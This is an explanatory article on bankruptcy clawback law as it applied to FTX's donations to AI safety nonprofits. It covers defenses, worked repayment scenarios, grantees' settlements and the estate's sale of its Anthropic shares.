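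The ruling protects charities less than it seems to. Phelps (2012), in *Charities*, says that the receiver had also claimed constructive fraud, which would have made Giant's intentions irrelevant, but that none of the judges addressed it. The lawyer Michael Cook (2012), in *Court Reverses 'Ponzi-Like' Fraudulent Transfer Ruling*, believes the receiver never made that claim, but agrees that it would have been easier to prove. He also thinks the charity would have lost if the presumption had applied, because it had given nothing of equivalent value for the gift.

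Seven months later the same appeals court ruled against political committees that had received contributions from a Ponzi scheme. The committees could not use the good-faith defense because they had given no equivalent value, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Political Contributions From Ponzi*. The court later withdrew and replaced that opinion to correct its explanation of why the receiver could sue, according to Gage's *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, Inc*. Trustees have also stretched the presumption too far in business cases. In *Faulkner v. Ford Motor Credit Co* (2022), which arose from the bankruptcy of a group of car dealerships, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas called the trustee's use of it improper.

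### Does FTX fit the presumption?

FTX was not a typical Ponzi scheme. It ran a real exchange that earned trading fees, and its customers deposited money to trade with, not to collect a promised return. Its managers committed a serious fraud by stealing those deposits, but that doesn't match the Fifth Circuit's definition of a Ponzi scheme, in which later investors' money creates false profits for earlier ones.

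The FTX estate can also prove intent by showing how the donations helped the fraud. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, from February 2026, accepted this approach in the suit against the AI nonprofit Goodly Labs. Chief Judge Karen Owens reasoned that donations made Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues look good, which helped hide the fraud and attract more investment. They needed that investment to cover the shortfall they had created in customers' accounts. Owens did not mention the Ponzi presumption.

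This reasoning could apply to almost any publicized gift from a fraudster, since most such gifts improve the giver's reputation. An anonymous gift would be harder to connect to the fraud. But Owens was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, and at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The Fifth Circuit ruled on evidence, and required proof that the cancer charity's donors had used their gifts to lure investors. The FTX estate may still have to produce similar proof.

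The estate must connect the particular payment to the fraud. The same court's *Memorandum Opinion and Orders on Motions to Dismiss*, from October 2024, dealt with the estate's attempt to recover money from FTX's purchase of a company called Embed. The estate had not explained how buying Embed furthered the fraud. This requirement matters less than it might for charities, because the estate can also claim constructive fraud, which requires proving only that FTX's companies were insolvent and got too little in return.

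Goodly also argued that the money had come from FTX's foundation, which was not bankrupt, but Owens let the claims go ahead. According to the estate, the same insiders controlled the foundation and the bankrupt companies, and the money moved from the companies through the foundation to Goodly in a single day. A charity therefore can't assume it is safe from such claims just because a foundation sent the money.

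Goodly's innocence did help it against a third claim, unjust enrichment, which normally requires some wrongdoing or mistake by the recipient. Owens dismissed that claim but gave the estate 30 days to seek permission to amend it. The two fraudulent transfer claims survived, and either would be enough to recover the money.

State law makes little difference for grants from the FTX Future Fund, because the fund paid them all in 2022, well within the two-year lookback period under federal bankruptcy law.

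A charity could argue that a trustee cannot collect more than the creditors are owed, because Section 550 allows recovery only "for the benefit of the estate". Some courts read the section this way. The defendants in the FTX estate's suit against the marketer Neil Patel made this argument, but the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order* called it premature. Repayments had only just begun, and the estate expected some creditors to receive far less than they were owed. The argument is stronger now that FTX's customers and general unsecured creditors have received more than 100% of their claims, but it would still fail if other creditors with valid claims remained unpaid.

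### The 1998 protection for donations

Congress created a narrow exemption three years after Posner's ruling. The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 protects a donation from constructive fraud claims if it is no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for that year. A larger donation is also protected if it is consistent with the donor's past giving. Courts add up the year's donations before applying the 15% limit, so a donor cannot avoid it by making many small gifts. The wording suggests that a donation slightly above the limit loses all protection, not just protection for the excess.

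The Act also stops trustees and creditors from using state law to reclaim a protected donation once the bankruptcy begins (Section 544(b)(2), in FindLaw's *11 U.S.C. § 544*). But the Act changed only bankruptcy law, so a charity can't use it as a defense when a receiver sues outside bankruptcy, as in the Douglas case.

Two other limits matter more for large gifts. The donor must be a natural person, not a company, and the Act does not protect donations made with actual intent to defraud. FTX's grantees can't rely on the Act because their money allegedly came from companies.

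The Act's history explains why it is so narrow. *A Trustee's Dilemma*, a 2025 ABI article by Arrowsmith and Falabella, traces the Act to worries about churchgoers who gave regularly to their church and then went bankrupt. Douglas Laycock, a law professor, told Congress that 97% of consumer bankruptcies left nothing for creditors. He feared that trustees would make churches their main source of money. He also told Congress that churches would still lose in cases of actual fraud, but argued that such cases were too rare to impose much of a burden overall.

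Arrowsmith and Falabella describe a case in which even gifts from an individual were not protected. Health Diagnostic Laboratory, a medical testing company, paid more than $221 million to its sales agent, BlueWave, and others under an illegal agreement. Floyd Calhoun Dent, one of BlueWave's owners, received over $38 million of it and gave two churches more than $1.7 million in total. When the laboratory went bankrupt, its trustee sued the churches as later recipients of the laboratory's money.

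The churches relied on the 1998 Act. The bankruptcy court refused to dismiss the lawsuits because the Act had changed section 548 but not section 550, which covers later recipients. This matters for AI safety groups because their money often passes through a foundation, an adviser or a pooled fund. Even if the last donor in the chain is an individual, the bankrupt debtor may be a company several steps back.

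A trustee can choose not to sue, and courts usually accept this decision if it is a reasonable business judgment, for example because the lawsuit would probably cost more than it would recover. But Arrowsmith and Falabella write that a trustee can hardly justify letting a charity with few defenses keep a large sum, since the trustee's duty is to the creditors. They were not neutral, since Arrowsmith was the trustee who sued the churches and Falabella was one of the lawyers. Still, the duty they describe is real, so a charity that received a large gift should not expect the trustee to spare it out of sympathy.

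### A worked claim

Suppose a company gave three unrestricted gifts to a research nonprofit and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The nonprofit has spent all but $150,000.

| Date of gift | Amount | Time before filing | Within two years (federal law) | Within four years (state law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | $400,000 | About 34 months | No | Yes |
| March 2021 | $600,000 | About 20 months | Yes | Yes |
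| June 2022 | $1,000,000 | About 5 months | Yes | Yes |
| **Total within reach** | | | **$1.6 million** | **$2 million** |

The trustee can claim more than the nonprofit has left. If the trustee wins, the nonprofit owes $1.6 million or $2 million, and would have to pay it out of its remaining $150,000 and whatever other donors give later. In practice the trustee may accept less, because it could collect little from a nonprofit that closes.

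The totals are maximums, and the state law total is harder to recover in full. To undo the January 2020 gift as constructive fraud, the trustee has to show that the company was already in financial trouble almost three years before it filed. If the company first became insolvent in early 2021, and the gift did not cause its troubles, the trustee would probably have to prove actual fraud.

Suppose the nonprofit granted half of the June gift to a second nonprofit. The trustee's total claim stays the same, but the trustee can collect up to $500,000 of it from the second nonprofit, which gave nothing in return for the grant. If the second nonprofit spent the money on a researcher's salary, the trustee normally can't recover it from the researcher, who did valuable work in exchange and didn't know about the company's problems. The first nonprofit might escape liability for the $500,000 if it only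 held the money for the second and had no say over its use, but that would be hard to argue if it chooses its own grantees.

The nonprofit would be better off if the June payment had been for services. Section 548(c) and Judge Gregg Costa of the Fifth Circuit both allow an innocent recipient to keep a payment "to the extent" of the value it gave. If the nonprofit had tested the company's AI system, and the market value of the tests was $700,000, only $300,000 of the $1 million payment would be at risk. Its total exposure would fall to $900,000 under federal law and $1.3 million under a four-year state law.

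The services have to be real and worth something to the debtor. Research that a nonprofit publishes for everyone may benefit the world but give the debtor nothing its creditors can use. Calling a gift a contract would not protect it. The FTX estate says FTX paid Patel and his companies more than $30 million for little or nothing in return, and that one of his firms charged FTX 12 times what it charged others. Judge Owens allowed the fraudulent transfer claims to continue.

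Contracts also carry a risk that gifts don't. A trustee can often recover payments the company made on old debts in the 90 days before bankruptcy, because they favor one creditor over the rest. If the company had paid in October 2022 for tests done that summer, the nonprofit might have had to return the money and wait for payment with the other creditors. Payment in advance avoids this risk because there is no old debt.

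Finally, suppose the donor was an individual who earned $4 million each year, made no other donations and had no intent to defraud. The 1998 Act would protect gifts of up to $600,000 a year. The gifts of $400,000 and $600,000 would be safe, even from claims under state law, but the $1 million gift would be exposed unless it was consistent with the donor's past giving.

| Version of the case | Most the trustee could claim under federal law | With a four-year state law |
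|---|---|---|
| Three gifts from a company | $1.6 million | $2 million |
| Half of the June gift passed on | $1.6 million, up to $500,000 of it from the second nonprofit | $2 million, with the same division |
| June payment bought $700,000 of services | $0.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Honest individual earning $4 million a year | $1 million | $1 million |

### Should the law spare charities?

In 2012, after the Minnesota businessman Tom Petters ran a $3.65 billion Ponzi scheme, the state cut its look-back period for donations to charities and religious organizations from six years to two. The change applied even to lawsuits already under way. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, the Petters trustee, Doug Kelley, estimated that only half of the $445 million he was seeking would remain recoverable.

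The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits supported the law, saying that charities receive gifts for particular programs and often have to spend them within a set time. Repaying a gift years later takes money from a charity's current work and from donors who had nothing to do with the fraud. Petters's victims had a competing claim to the money. A federal prosecutor said they included elderly and disabled people who had lost their life savings, and none of them had chosen to donate.

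In the Douglas case, the receiver had recovered $12 million by the time of the appeal, enough to repay each investor 40% of their losses, which implies total losses of about $30 million. The $509,000 from the religious organizations would add less than two percentage points to that repayment, even if collecting it cost nothing. An investor who had lost $50,000 would get about $850 more, while the five organizations would have to repay half a million dollars they had already spent. By contrast, Kelley's estimate implies that Minnesota's reform could cost creditors more than $220 million.

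Minnesota's rule is a crude compromise because it depends only on the age of a gift. It protects a charity that still has a three-year-old gift in the bank, but not one that spent a gift on salaries just before the donor went bankrupt. It also doesn't change the federal two-year period. In the worked case, the rule would save the nonprofit at most $400,000, and the nonprofit would still owe $1.6 million.

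It would be fairer to protect money that a charity spent in good faith, in line with its normal budget, before it had any reason to suspect the donor. The nonprofit in the worked case would then return only its remaining $150,000. This rule would mostly address Posner's worry that recipients would rush to spend suspect money, because it wouldn't protect sudden or unusual spending. Creditors would lose a claim to $1.45 million that the nonprofit probably couldn't pay in full. They would lose more if a rich university had spent the gift, since it could repay the money, so the protection could be limited to charities that would have to cut their work to repay.

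Extending the 1998 Act to companies would be simpler but would protect the wrong gifts. An insolvent company with high revenue could give away 15% of it each year, and its creditors could recover the money only by proving intent to defraud.

English law already gives judges some of the flexibility that Posner lacked. The Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court reverse a gift that an insolvent company made in the two years before insolvency proceedings began, or five years for an individual. There is no fixed look-back period if the donor meant to put money beyond creditors' reach. The Act has no 15% rule, but it requires the court to make whatever order it thinks fit to restore the earlier position, which leaves more room to consider what a charity has already spent.

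## Answering a demand for repayment

FTX's grantees had few legal defenses, and many had to decide what to do with the money months before anyone formally asked for it. Some set it aside at once, some had already spent it, and a few would not talk to the estate. Their experience is the closest thing to a guide for a safety nonprofit whose funder collapses, but the grantees differed so much that it is hard to tell which choices affected their outcomes.

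### The first weeks

The organization should first stop spending the failed funder's money and put whatever is left in a separate account. It should make no new commitments and pay salaries, which still fall due, from other income. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation earlier in 2022 and had not spent most of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It promised to set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly.

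Immediately repaying the foundation would have been risky, because a grantee might have had to pay again. Many grants came through the foundation, which was not bankrupt, but the claim for repayment belonged to the bankrupt companies. In *Process for returning FTX funds announced* (2022), Molly, then Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, advised grantees to get a signed release of claims in exchange for any payment.

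The next step is to list every transfer, with the date, the amount and the payer named on the bank statement. The list should also show how much of each transfer the organization had spent, promised under a contract or passed on to others by the day of the bankruptcy. It should include money that the funder paid on the organization's behalf. For example, FTX had covered a $1 million deposit that a neutral escrow company held while Lightcone Infrastructure bought property. The sale closed a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the escrow company could not reach the FTX company it was supposed to repay. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, tried to put the estate in touch with the escrow company, but the estate still demanded the $1 million from Lightcone.

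The list should also include any grants the funder promised but hasn't paid. If a promise was legally binding, the charity may itself be a creditor, and it has to file its claim by the court's deadline. In 2022 it was unclear whether FTX's unsecured creditors would get anything, but under its later repayment plan they were expected to recover their claims in full.

The organization then needs a bankruptcy lawyer. One who already represents another grantee will know how the estate operates and bill fewer hours learning the case. Until the lawyer advises otherwise, nobody should delete emails or speculate in writing about what the organization knew. In later updates on the case, Molly urged people to assume that FTX's lawyers would read their comments.

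Staff need to hear early how many months of salary are safe. Other donors need to know whether their gifts might go to the estate. Effective Ventures faced this question in the middle of a fundraising season, when readers of a discussion Habryka started worried that ordinary donations to the Long-Term Future Fund would help pay for a settlement. Effective Ventures replied that no new donations would be used.

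### Whether to answer the estate

FTX's new management opened a process for voluntary returns in December 2022 and said it would sue recipients who did not use it. It planned to charge interest only from the day it sued, so waiting until then would not increase what a recipient owed.

Habryka spent months interviewing lawyers, and nearly all of them told him not to reply to the estate yet. They thought it was unclear whether the estate could settle such claims, and warned that it would use any reply against Lightcone. He followed their advice and left some of the estate's messages unanswered, which the estate mentioned when it sued. He now thinks the advice was "kind of a mistake".

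The Center for AI Safety, which organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, had received at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), it also declined to account for the money voluntarily. A phone call in August 2023 and emails in early October did not resolve the matter, and the center did not answer a formal request sent on 10 October. On 25 October, the estate asked the court for a subpoena, an order to hand over information, as Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported. It is unclear whether the center later repaid anything.

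An organization can reasonably wait to reply for the first few weeks, while nobody knows who owns the claim or what the organization could afford. After that, silence mainly gives the estate a reason to go to court. A lawyer can check that the letter is real and acknowledge it briefly without disclosing any figures. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher with $33,000 in FTX grants, ignored an email about repayment because it looked like a scam, and never heard from the sender again.

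The estate may ask for a tolling agreement, which pauses its deadline for suing. Signing one gives both sides time to negotiate, but the organization gives up the chance that the deadline will pass before the estate sues. An organization facing a small claim has more to lose by signing, since the estate might otherwise never sue.

### What the estate chose to pursue

The bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner in March 2024 to review the investigations into FTX. FTX's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, gave the examiner a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. The firm had pursued the donations in order of size, starting with the largest, and worked with a second firm on the smaller ones. It decided not to pursue the smallest because doing so would probably cost more than it recovered. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without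 suing any of them.

That is an average of less than $1.4 million each. If the total includes the $26.8 million that Effective Ventures had agreed to pay, the others paid an average of about $900,000 each. Elizabeth's *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* puts FTX's philanthropic giving at $190 million. On that figure, the estate had recovered more than a third of the money from only a small fraction of the recipients.

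The estate also tried to make settling cheaper. In August 2023 it proposed a procedure for settling claims of up to $7 million without a separate court order for each, as long as nobody entitled to be notified objected. It had first asked for a $10 million limit, but the U.S. Trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcies, objected that this was far too high for a "small" claim, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Debtors Revise Settlement Proposal After Objection From U.S. Trustee* (2023). The claims against ARC and Lightcone were under $7 million.

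A demand letter did not mean that a lawsuit would follow. Letters cost the estate almost nothing to send, and some people with grants of less than $50,000 received them. The letters did not extend the estate's deadline for suing. By late November 2024, an American grantee was probably safe if it had not been sued and had not signed a tolling agreement. Grantees abroad could be less sure, because their countries may allow more time. One recipient in New Zealand, for example, expected to wait six years.

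### How the grantees fared

| Grantee | Money from FTX | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million | Set it aside in 2022 | Returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs |
| Effective Ventures US | $22.54 million in 2022, about $2.7 million in 2018–19 | Negotiated | Agreed in late 2023 to pay $22.54 million |
| Effective Ventures UK | $4.25 million in 2022 | Negotiated | Paid all of it |
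| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Declined to give an accounting | Subpoena motion in October 2023 |
| Lightcone | About $4 million, plus the disputed escrow deposit | Offered about $700,000 | Sued, then settled for $1.7 million in 2024 |
| Goodly Labs | Disputed in court | Asked the court to dismiss the case | Main claims still alive in February 2026 |

The two Effective Ventures charities paid $26,786,503 in total, which was all the money they had received from FTX in 2022. In return, the estate gave up its claim to the money from 2018–19. The American charity therefore paid back about 89% of everything it had ever received from FTX. In the discussion that Habryka started, one commenter thought the American charity had much better defenses for the 2018 payments, because they were more than four years old and FTX's trading firm, Alameda, may have been solvent at the time.

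The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned its FTX money through a settlement. Outside AI safety, Stanford University agreed to give back $5.5 million, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. Stanford could repay the money without closing anything, so its decision is a poor model for a group with a few months of funding left.

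Lightcone had spent or committed almost all its grants by the time FTX collapsed. It offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, and the estate refused without making a counteroffer. Lightcone eventually settled for about 43% of the $4 million in grants. Legal fees came to another 15%, about $600,000, for a total cost of $2.3 million. Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the case.

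The estate may have doubted that Lightcone was as poor as it seemed. Lightcone had recently bought a hotel property for $16.5 million, though with a large mortgage. Lightcone was also legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), its fiscal sponsor (the charity that received and held money for it). The estate sent its letters to CFAR and also sued it. When a commenter asked whether the $700,000 offer was meant to settle the claims against CFAR as well, Habryka said that answering might break legal privilege.

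Habryka had set up a separate nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure Inc., for future projects. But the estate sued it too, though by his account its main activity had been receiving a $50 deposit.

Effective Ventures had a similar problem on a larger scale. It was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers group 80,000 Hours and several other projects, so a claim over one project's grant was made against the charity that held all their money. When it announced the settlements, it also said its projects would become independent organizations.

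### Settle or fight?

Whether to fight a claim depends partly on simple arithmetic:

expected cost of fighting = chance of losing × claim + legal fees

Suppose the estate demands $1 million, the charity has an 80% chance of losing, and a full defense costs $250,000. Fighting then costs 0.8 × $1 million + $250,000 = $1.05 million on average, which is $50,000 more than paying the whole claim. Fighting is cheaper than paying in full only if the chance of losing is below

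1 − legal fees ÷ claim

which is 75% here.

| Case | Chance of losing | Claim | Legal fees | Expected cost of fighting | Compared with paying in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 80% | $1 million | $250,000 | $1.05 million | $50,000 more |
| Better defense | 50% | $1 million | $250,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 less |
| Small claim | 80% | $200,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 | $210,000 more |
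| Large claim | 80% | $5 million | $600,000 | $4.6 million | $400,000 less |
| Two years' interest at 5% | 80% | $1.1 million by judgment | $250,000 | $1.13 million | $130,000 more |

The estate would also have to pay for a trial, so a charity rarely has to choose between a trial and full payment. If the estate would spend $200,000 on the basic case, it can expect to gain $600,000 by going to trial. Any settlement between $600,000 and $1 million leaves both sides better off than a trial would. The estate would expect to lose $40,000 by suing over the small claim, so it should accept almost any offer or drop the matter. This matches what Sullivan & Cromwell told the examiner about the smallest donations. But a charity can't be sure of the estate's costs, which fall if its lawyers can reuse the same arguments against many recipients.

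Inability to pay changes the answer more than anything else. Suppose the charity in the basic case has only $400,000. If it spends $250,000 on lawyers, only $150,000 remains for the estate to collect. The estate would have to spend $200,000 for an 80% chance of getting that, which is worth $120,000. If the charity instead pays the estate $200,000 at the start, the estate gains and the charity survives with $200,000. To get such a deal, the charity has to show the estate how little it has, by sharing its bank statements, budget and debts before it spends the money on lawyers.

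There is some precedent for leniency in the bankruptcy of Bernard Madoff's investment firm, a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in 2008. A commenter on Molly's post pointed out that the trustee dropped or decided not to bring 533 claims because of hardship. Recipients who had acted in good faith normally settled for about 95% of the claim, but Hadassah, a charity that supports hospitals in Jerusalem, settled for about 58% so that a hospital would not have to close. The comparison with grants is loose because the trustee was mostly recovering false investment profits.

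Having a rich supporter can make an organization less convincing when it says it can't afford to repay. Lightcone eventually paid well over its original offer, using money from Jaan Tallinn and the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. There is no evidence that the estate held out because it expected donors to help, but any creditor would consider the possibility. Donors who are willing to pay for a settlement should be careful about saying so before the two sides agree on a figure.

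The formula also leaves out the leaders' time and the value of the organization's future work. If losing would force the organization to close, and its supporters would pay $2 million to keep it open, an 80% chance of losing adds $1.6 million to the cost of fighting. But few defendants spend the whole $250,000, because most can still settle before trial.

Before signing, the charity should ask its lawyer whether it could become a creditor for the amount it returns. Bankruptcy law sometimes allows this, and when creditors are being paid 100% of their claims, the charity would recover nearly all of that money. The argument is weak for a donation, since the charity gave the funder nothing in exchange. But signing a general release would probably give up the right without getting anything in return, and at least one FTX grantee did not know to ask about it.

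### Do grantees owe money they have already spent?

Most people who debated this agreed that grantees should return unspent money, but they disagreed about the rest. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* urged grantees to help the estate recover money, and contrasted this with a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published the day after the bankruptcy. Yudkowsky argued that people should not harm themselves by returning money for services they had already provided. The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest, because Yudkowsky was mainly writing about money that grantees had earned.

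Elizabeth took a middle position. About 20% of her grant money was left when FTX collapsed. After the legal deadline had passed, she decided that she could not justify keeping it. She emailed the estate for months, got no answer, and planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks. She chose a cause FTX had shown no interest in because she did not want the theft to fund the thieves' favorite projects. In her view, a norm that people may steal for a good enough reason would destroy the trust that makes a rich economy possible.

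She did not think she owed the other 80%. She wrote that accepting a grant in good faith "shouldn't come with a bill," and she defined "spent" broadly to include taxes due on a grant and the cost of moving home for someone who had changed countries because of it.

A commenter replied that charities owe more than individuals do. A researcher paid by FTX gave up other work to earn the money, but a cancer charity that spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research has done what it exists to do, and returning the sum leaves it roughly where it would have been without the gift. This argument works for a large charity, which can offset the extra research it has already done by doing $500,000 less the next year. It fails for a group that would have to close, because the group would lose far more by closing than it gained from the gift.

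ARC made a similar distinction. It called its own decision particularly straightforward because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were happy to replace the money. It thought the decision was more complex for organizations that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

Habryka thinks bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" in how it treats nonprofits. A commenter replied that Lightcone had at least got something for its mission out of the grants, while FTX's victims had got nothing. Lightcone received all the transfers within about seven months in 2022. If charities could always keep such recent gifts, the owner of a failing company could give its remaining money to favorite causes instead of paying its debts.

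A charity that can repay spent money without serious damage to its work should probably do so, even if the estate never asks. One that cannot should offer what it can afford. Neither principle gives an exact figure, and a charity will be tempted to underestimate its own ability to pay. An independent accountant's estimate would make the offer more credible to both the estate and the public.

### Does repaying creditors in full settle the matter?

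ARC said in 2022 that it might change its mind if FTX's customers were unexpectedly made whole. This looked likely by early 2024, when a lawyer for the estate told the court that customers and creditors would probably be repaid in full (Axios, *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors*, 2024). The estate sued Lightcone anyway, and ARC returned its grant that year. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to pay 98% of creditors about 119% of their claims (PYMNTS, *FTX Creditors Will Earn 119% Profit in Bankruptcy Settlement*, 2024).

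Those percentages are based on November 2022 prices, which the crisis had pushed down. Blockworks' *The FTX saga is finally coming to an end* noted that bitcoin's price had nearly quadrupled since then, so even 119% of a customer's claim for one bitcoin would buy less than a third of one. The estate's financial adviser told the court that it could not return the coins because FTX "never had the crypto."

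Repayment also cannot undo some of the harm. Fortune reported that Sunil Kavuri, who lost $2 million and became an advocate for other customers, told followers that the years of waiting had brought "suicides, depression, divorces".

It therefore seems wrong to say that the victims have lost nothing. But a charity's money might not help them, because once customers have been paid their claims with interest, further money may go to government claims or other creditors. A charity that wants to repay only to help the victims should ask the estate who would receive the money. If it wants to repay because it believes it should not benefit from theft, the answer matters less, and it can give the money elsewhere if the estate declines it.

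### Should other donors pay?

An organization that has already spent a grant has to pay for a settlement with someone else's money. In 2023 Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the fund's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing debts.

Tallinn and the fund's parent organization later provided the $1.7 million, but most of it was an advance on Lightcone's later grants. Up to $1.29 million was to be withheld from those grants, a limit that would be reached after $2.58 million in recommended grants. The remaining $410,000 or so was a gift.

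A donor can reasonably refuse to help. The donor gave nothing to FTX and received nothing from it, and $1.7 million could support other research instead of going to creditors who already expect full repayment. If donors always stepped in, estates would also have less reason to settle for what a charity can afford. But the donor may lose much more if the organization closes. Someone who would otherwise spend $3 million building a replacement saves $1.3 million by paying a $1.7 million settlement.

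Most importantly, donors should know if their money will go toward a repayment. Effective Ventures met this standard. The money for its settlement either came from FTX originally or was used with the support of the donors who gave it, and its projects could tell new donors that their gifts would not go to the FTX estate. An organization that cannot promise this should tell donors how large the claim is before it accepts their money. Some donors will wait to give until the case is over, which is another reason to settle early.

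## When an investor's shares must be sold

Anthropic received more money from FTX than all of FTX's charities did combined, and it did not have to return any of it. FTX had received Anthropic shares in exchange for the $500 million, so the estate could hardly argue, as it did against the charities, that FTX had got too little in return. The estate kept the shares and looked for buyers, so Anthropic faced a change in the shares' ownership that it could only partly control.

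### How the estate sold the shares

When FTX collapsed, outsiders could not tell what a buyer of its Anthropic shares would get. In the online discussion *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a commenter pointed out that this depended almost entirely on Anthropic's governing documents, which were not public. The commenter thought the shares might carry no votes and expected it to be very hard to recover anything close to what FTX had paid.

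The first guess was right, since FTX held Class B shares without votes, according to a March 2024 CNBC report that Newsio reprinted. The second was wrong, though the estate didn't prove this until 2024. An earlier attempt to sell stopped in June 2023 after months of due diligence, according to cryptonewz (2024).

FTX's stake had also shrunk as a share of the company because Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors. FTX originally bought 13.5% of Anthropic, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). By early 2024 it held 7.84%, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*.

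Some FTX customers objected to a sale, arguing that the shares belonged to them and not to the estate because Sam Bankman-Fried had bought them with stolen deposits. If the court had agreed, the proceeds would have gone only to customers instead of to all the creditors. The estate settled the objection by letting these customers claim the proceeds later, and the Delaware bankruptcy court approved a sale in February 2024 without deciding who owned the shares. The dispute made little difference to Anthropic, since customers who wanted cash would have sold the shares too.

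The estate had asked for permission to sell in portions at "optimal" times, according to Blockworks. It filed the first sale on 22 March, with objections due by 1 April. cryptonewz (2024) reported that two dozen institutions were buying. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale* covered the sale of the rest.

| | First sale, March 2024 | Second sale, about ten weeks later |
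|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 29.5 million | About 15 million |
| Price per share | $30 | $30 |
| Proceeds | $884,109,327 | Just over $452 million |
| Largest buyer | ATIC, owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment company Mubadala | G Squared, a venture capital fund |
| Largest buyer's purchase | 16,664,167 shares for $500 million (57%) | 4.5 million shares for about $135 million (30%) |

The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, or $2.67 for every dollar FTX had invested. Grigera Naón attributes the whole sum to the trading firm Jane Street, but there were many other buyers, including the Ford Foundation.

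Grigera Naón also writes of "firesale prices", which does not fit the figures. According to Newsio, the estate was selling at Anthropic's latest valuation, $18.4 billion, so buyers got little or no discount. It probably helped that the estate could let its first attempt fail and wait for a better market. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) describes a sale that involved no court. In the summer of 2026, the investment fund Situational Awareness, run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, sold its stake at that discount during six days of dealmaking that included a 12-hour deadline. A seller's lack of time seems to lower the price more than a bankruptcy does, though two cases can't establish a rule.

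### Who chose the new owners

Anthropic's founders had the right to reject potential investors but were not involved in the fundraising, according to The Decoder's summary of CNBC's reporting. Reuters, citing the same reporting, described Anthropic as weighing several sovereign wealth funds, which suggests a more active role. In both accounts, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia. One of CNBC's sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security.

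They did not rule out the United Arab Emirates, and ATIC bought more than a third of what the estate sold. The purchase made ATIC, a Gulf state's investment company, one of Anthropic's larger outside shareholders more than a year before Dario Amodei's message to staff about Gulf money. The reason he gave in that message, Anthropic's need for capital, does not apply to the FTX sale, because all of ATIC's $500 million went to FTX's creditors.

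Neither Anthropic nor the estate published the criteria that allowed Abu Dhabi but not Saudi Arabia to buy the shares. The US government could have applied its own criteria. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* notes that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreign purchases that threaten national security. There is no public sign that the committee intervened, and it had less reason to because the stake was about 3% and carried no voting rights.

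The shares' lack of votes protected Anthropic more than the veto did. No buyer could elect a director or join other stockholders in changing the company's trust. If the shares had carried votes, the first sale alone would have spread about 5% of the company's votes among two dozen institutions, and Anthropic would have had to care who each one was.

Even so, an owner without votes can become important later by offering more money. Mubadala helped found MGX, which later co-led one of Anthropic's funding rounds. There is no evidence that Mubadala's purchase led to MGX's investment, and MGX could have invested anyway. But a company that lets a very rich buyer take over a bankrupt investor's shares should assume the buyer may want to invest again.

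### What a bankruptcy court does with transfer limits

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets an estate sell property outside its normal business after notice and a hearing. The judge normally looks for a sound business reason, a fair price and a buyer who acted in good faith. Nobody at the hearing has to consider whether the buyer would be a good owner for the company whose shares are being sold. The estate's managers would neglect their duty if they took a much lower bid because the company preferred that bidder.

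The estate still gets only what the bankrupt investor owned, so any limits on who can buy the shares generally apply to the estate too. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, enforces such limits against a holder who knew of them or whose share certificate states them conspicuously. How enforceable the limits remain in bankruptcy depends on what triggers them.

| Term | What it does | Strength in a court-approved sale |
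|---|---|---|
| Right of first refusal | The company or its investors can buy at the price an outsider has offered | Fairly strong if it covers every sale, but a judge may set it aside if it would drive bidders away |
| Consent right | The seller needs the company's approval of the buyer | Weaker, since the estate can argue that a refusal is unreasonable and costs creditors money |
| Ban on certain classes of buyer | The seller cannot sell to competitors, for example | Fairly strong if the ban has a clear reason |
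| Forced buyback if the holder goes bankrupt | The company takes the shares back cheaply | Very weak, because the Code overrides most terms that bankruptcy itself triggers |

A right of first refusal is only useful if its holder has the cash to match the offer. To keep ATIC out this way, Anthropic would have had to find $500 million, as much as FTX had invested, and spend it on its own shares instead of on computing. A company can avoid this by making the right transferable, so that an existing investor can match the offer instead.

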